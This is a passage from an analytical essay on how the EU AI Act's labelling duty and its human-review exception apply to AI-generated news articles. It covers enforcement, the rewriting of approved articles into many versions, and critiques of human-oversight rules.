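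The law therefore allows a publisher to print an article that no human has reviewed, as long as it carries a clear label. A label would not have satisfied the oversight clause in Politico's contract.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly, to include politics, health, consumer safety, and economic or cultural developments that people may debate. Examples include an AI summary of a newspaper's own article about a town council decision, and a lifestyle article, partly altered by AI, that compares diets for people with a particular disease.

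The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with no delay for publishers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* mentions a transitional period, until 2 December, for AI systems already on the market. Under the guidelines, this extension covers only Article 50(2), which requires the makers of AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output. A newspaper that used an older chatbot still had to label its articles from August. Articles published before then need no label, but an article drafted in July and published in September needs one unless it qualifies for the exception.

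The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a local news site with a turnover of €400,000 could pay at most €12,000.

### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice. Spelling checks, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" are not enough. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

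Having a policy is not enough either. Politiken's rules required someone to check the AI-generated fact box it ran in 2025, but according to the editor-in-chief, nobody did. If the paper published that box today, the box would need a label, assuming an author's prizes and books count as a matter of public interest.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. When the European Commission (2026) approved the text in July, it noted that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers translations.

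Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. The European Commission and a board of member states have judged the code adequate. Signatories commit to having a policy for human review or editorial control before publication, and to making sure someone holds editorial responsibility. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies may meet the conditions of the exception by following their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. The law firm Bristows notes that other organisations must set up a review process before they publish.

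### An editor who never opens the source

Suppose a reporter has AI draft a story from a long government report. An editor reads the draft, improves two sentences and approves it without opening the report. Does the story need a label?

A newspaper probably doesn't have to label an AI-written story if the reporter carefully compared the draft with the source report before the final review. The guidelines allow review by one or more people and don't require the last reviewer to check the facts. If the reporter didn't make that comparison and no other reviewer checked the facts, the paper should label the story.

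The paper could try to defend itself by citing its existing procedures, which the Commission allows media companies to rely on. Desk editors rarely open a source, so the paper could argue that it treated the AI draft like any other story. That is hard to reconcile with fact-checking as a minimum, since the reporter in this example had not checked the draft either. But the guidelines leave room for the argument, and a court may eventually have to decide it.

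A publisher may not have to label AI text it buys from someone else. Under the guidelines, a company is not a deployer if it only distributes the text and has no authority over how its maker used the AI. If a European newspaper now bought a section like the Chicago Sun-Times's summer guide, the duty to label it would probably fall on the freelancer who used ChatGPT, and readers would see no label unless the freelancer had disclosed using it.

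A newsroom may not know when its own staff use AI either. An editor and manager at a German public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that she might use her own AI at work despite her employer's restrictions, because the in-house tool didn't meet all her needs. If her employer doesn't know that AI was involved in a text, it can't label the text or arrange a special check.

### One approved report, many versions

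According to the Commission, if AI modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after an editor has signed it off, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated. If an editor properly checks a report and AI then rewrites it for teenagers, specialists and language learners, the original needs no label, but each new version needs either a label or its own review.

A publisher might object that the software changed only the form. Many of the media professionals Yu and colleagues interviewed were similarly willing to let AI handle length, tone and language as long as people kept control of the meaning. The guidelines partly support this objection, because they also describe the change that ends the exemption as "substantive".

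Yu and colleagues tested how well language models preserved the meaning of 12 articles when adapting them for five kinds of audience. For each article, a researcher had listed two to four pieces of essential information, such as a central claim or a qualification to the evidence, and a journalist had cross-checked the list. None of the adaptations lost the main idea, but they kept only about 75% of the essential pieces. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by about five percentage points.

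The omissions also differed between readers. The researchers compared Google Gemini's versions for specialists with its versions for people reading at an intermediate language level. About a third of the essential pieces that appeared in at least one version of a pair were missing from the other.

If an article has three essential pieces and each has an independent 75% chance of being kept, a version includes all three only 42% of the time (0.75^3), and all five versions are complete about 1% of the time. In practice the omissions are probably not independent, since a model may drop the same awkward qualification every time, so more sets of five would be complete than this calculation suggests. Twelve articles is also a small sample, and deciding what is essential is partly subjective. Still, the results are good evidence that rewriting an article in a new form can easily change its substance.

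A fact-check could miss an omission, because every sentence in a version may be true even though the sentence that limits the claim is gone. The reviewer would have to compare each version with the original to find what is missing. One interviewee produces ten short versions of an article and checks them for accuracy. At three minutes each, ten versions would take half an hour and a thousand would take 50 hours. A manager at a German broadcaster told the researchers that journalists could not read every little bit of so many versions.

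A label is therefore the only realistic way to comply when an article has a thousand versions. The label would help readers more if it linked to the article the editor approved.

A version written for a single subscriber might not need even that. The duty covers only published text, which the Commission defines as text that a fairly large and indeterminate number of people can read. Its example of unpublished text is a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can read. A newspaper could argue that an article rewritten for one reader is also unpublished. The counterargument is that the newspaper, not the reader, decided to produce it, and sends similar versions to thousands of people. If the newspaper's argument succeeded, the duty would not cover the versions that editors are least able to check.

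### The case for a duty, and its costs

When a duty is enforceable, someone other than the publisher can challenge a violation. Politico's union could go to an arbitrator, and under the AI Act anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. A law also covers a publisher's competitors, which matters because an outlet that pays people to check AI drafts has higher costs than one that doesn't, and without labels readers can't easily tell the two apart.

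A duty of real review would also limit how much AI text a publisher can put out unlabelled. A newsroom with more AI drafts than its editors have time to check would have to hire more editors, publish less or label the unchecked articles. Naito is mainly concerned with institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how many applications arrive. A newsroom can decide how much to publish, so it can't blame volume for overloading its reviewers.

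These rules work only if someone can tell a real review from a recorded click. Publishers have a motive to fake reviews, because labels put readers off. Naito cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated, whether or not it was true. A publisher can avoid the label by claiming the exception for human review, and the easiest way to claim it is to have someone press a button.

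Records may not expose a cursory review. The first draft of the EU's code asked publishers that relied on the exception to log who reviewed each text and on what date, according to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*. An editor who approved 60 articles in an hour could still complete such a log perfectly. A record of when the editor opened each source and which passages they compared would be more informative. An inspector could then pick 20 articles at random and check whether the passages support the claims.

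But inspections like this could threaten press freedom. To judge whether an editor's review was substantive, an official may have to look at drafts, notes and perhaps material from confidential sources. A government that disliked a newspaper could ask to see them often. The Commission reduces this risk by accepting existing professional standards as evidence. But it warns that organisations that don't sign the code may receive more requests for information, which puts some pressure on them to join a supposedly voluntary scheme.

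Press regulators can enforce a similar duty without involving a government ministry. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the British regulator Impress, requires human review of every use of AI that leads to published journalism. A publisher that skips the review but gets the facts right does not breach the accuracy clause of IPSO, a rival regulator. Impress could act before an error appears, but it would need to find out what happened inside the newsroom.

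New York legislators introduced the NY FAIR News Act in February 2026. As introduced, the bill would have required publishers to label news substantially created by generative AI and also to have a person review it before publication, whereas publishers in Europe can choose between the two. Such a law would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because American courts are wary of letting governments tell newspapers what to print.

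Labeling an article takes a small outlet almost no work, but reviewing 30 AI-assisted articles a week at half an hour each would take 15 hours, which is a lot for a staff of two. The European rule lets outlets choose between the two, so it is easier on small ones than a strict duty of review would be. But if labels make readers trust an article less, the outlets that can't afford editors will suffer most, and some may claim a review they didn't do.

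### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

The technology policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and cited evidence suggesting that people can't perform the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the human overseer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong.

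The European exception is open to the same criticism, because it lets a publisher omit the warning label even when human review misses most errors. If a newspaper's reviewers catch 40% of its faulty AI drafts, it publishes the other 60%, and it may leave them unlabeled because a person reviewed them.

One reply is that checking news is often easier than the tasks Green had in mind. An editor can check a quotation against a recording if somebody supplies it, while an official reviewing an algorithm's prediction that a defendant will commit another crime has no answer to look up. In the Australian experiment, people who had the full article caught far more false answers than those who had only an AI's explanation. A rule that specifies what reviewers must compare could therefore be much more effective than one that only requires their approval.

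Another reply is that removing the duty wouldn't necessarily remove the AI. Politico launched both products without any human review, and the oversight clause helped the union get them shut down. But the clause might have legitimised Report Builder if management had assigned one editor to approve hundreds of reports a day, because the company could then have claimed to be complying.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and win public approval before adopting it. Few journalists would want a public body to approve a newspaper's software. Politico's contract has a version of this that suits the press better, because management must give 60 days' notice and bargain with the journalists before launching a tool. That is enough time to give editors a few hundred test drafts with planted errors and show the union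 how many they caught.
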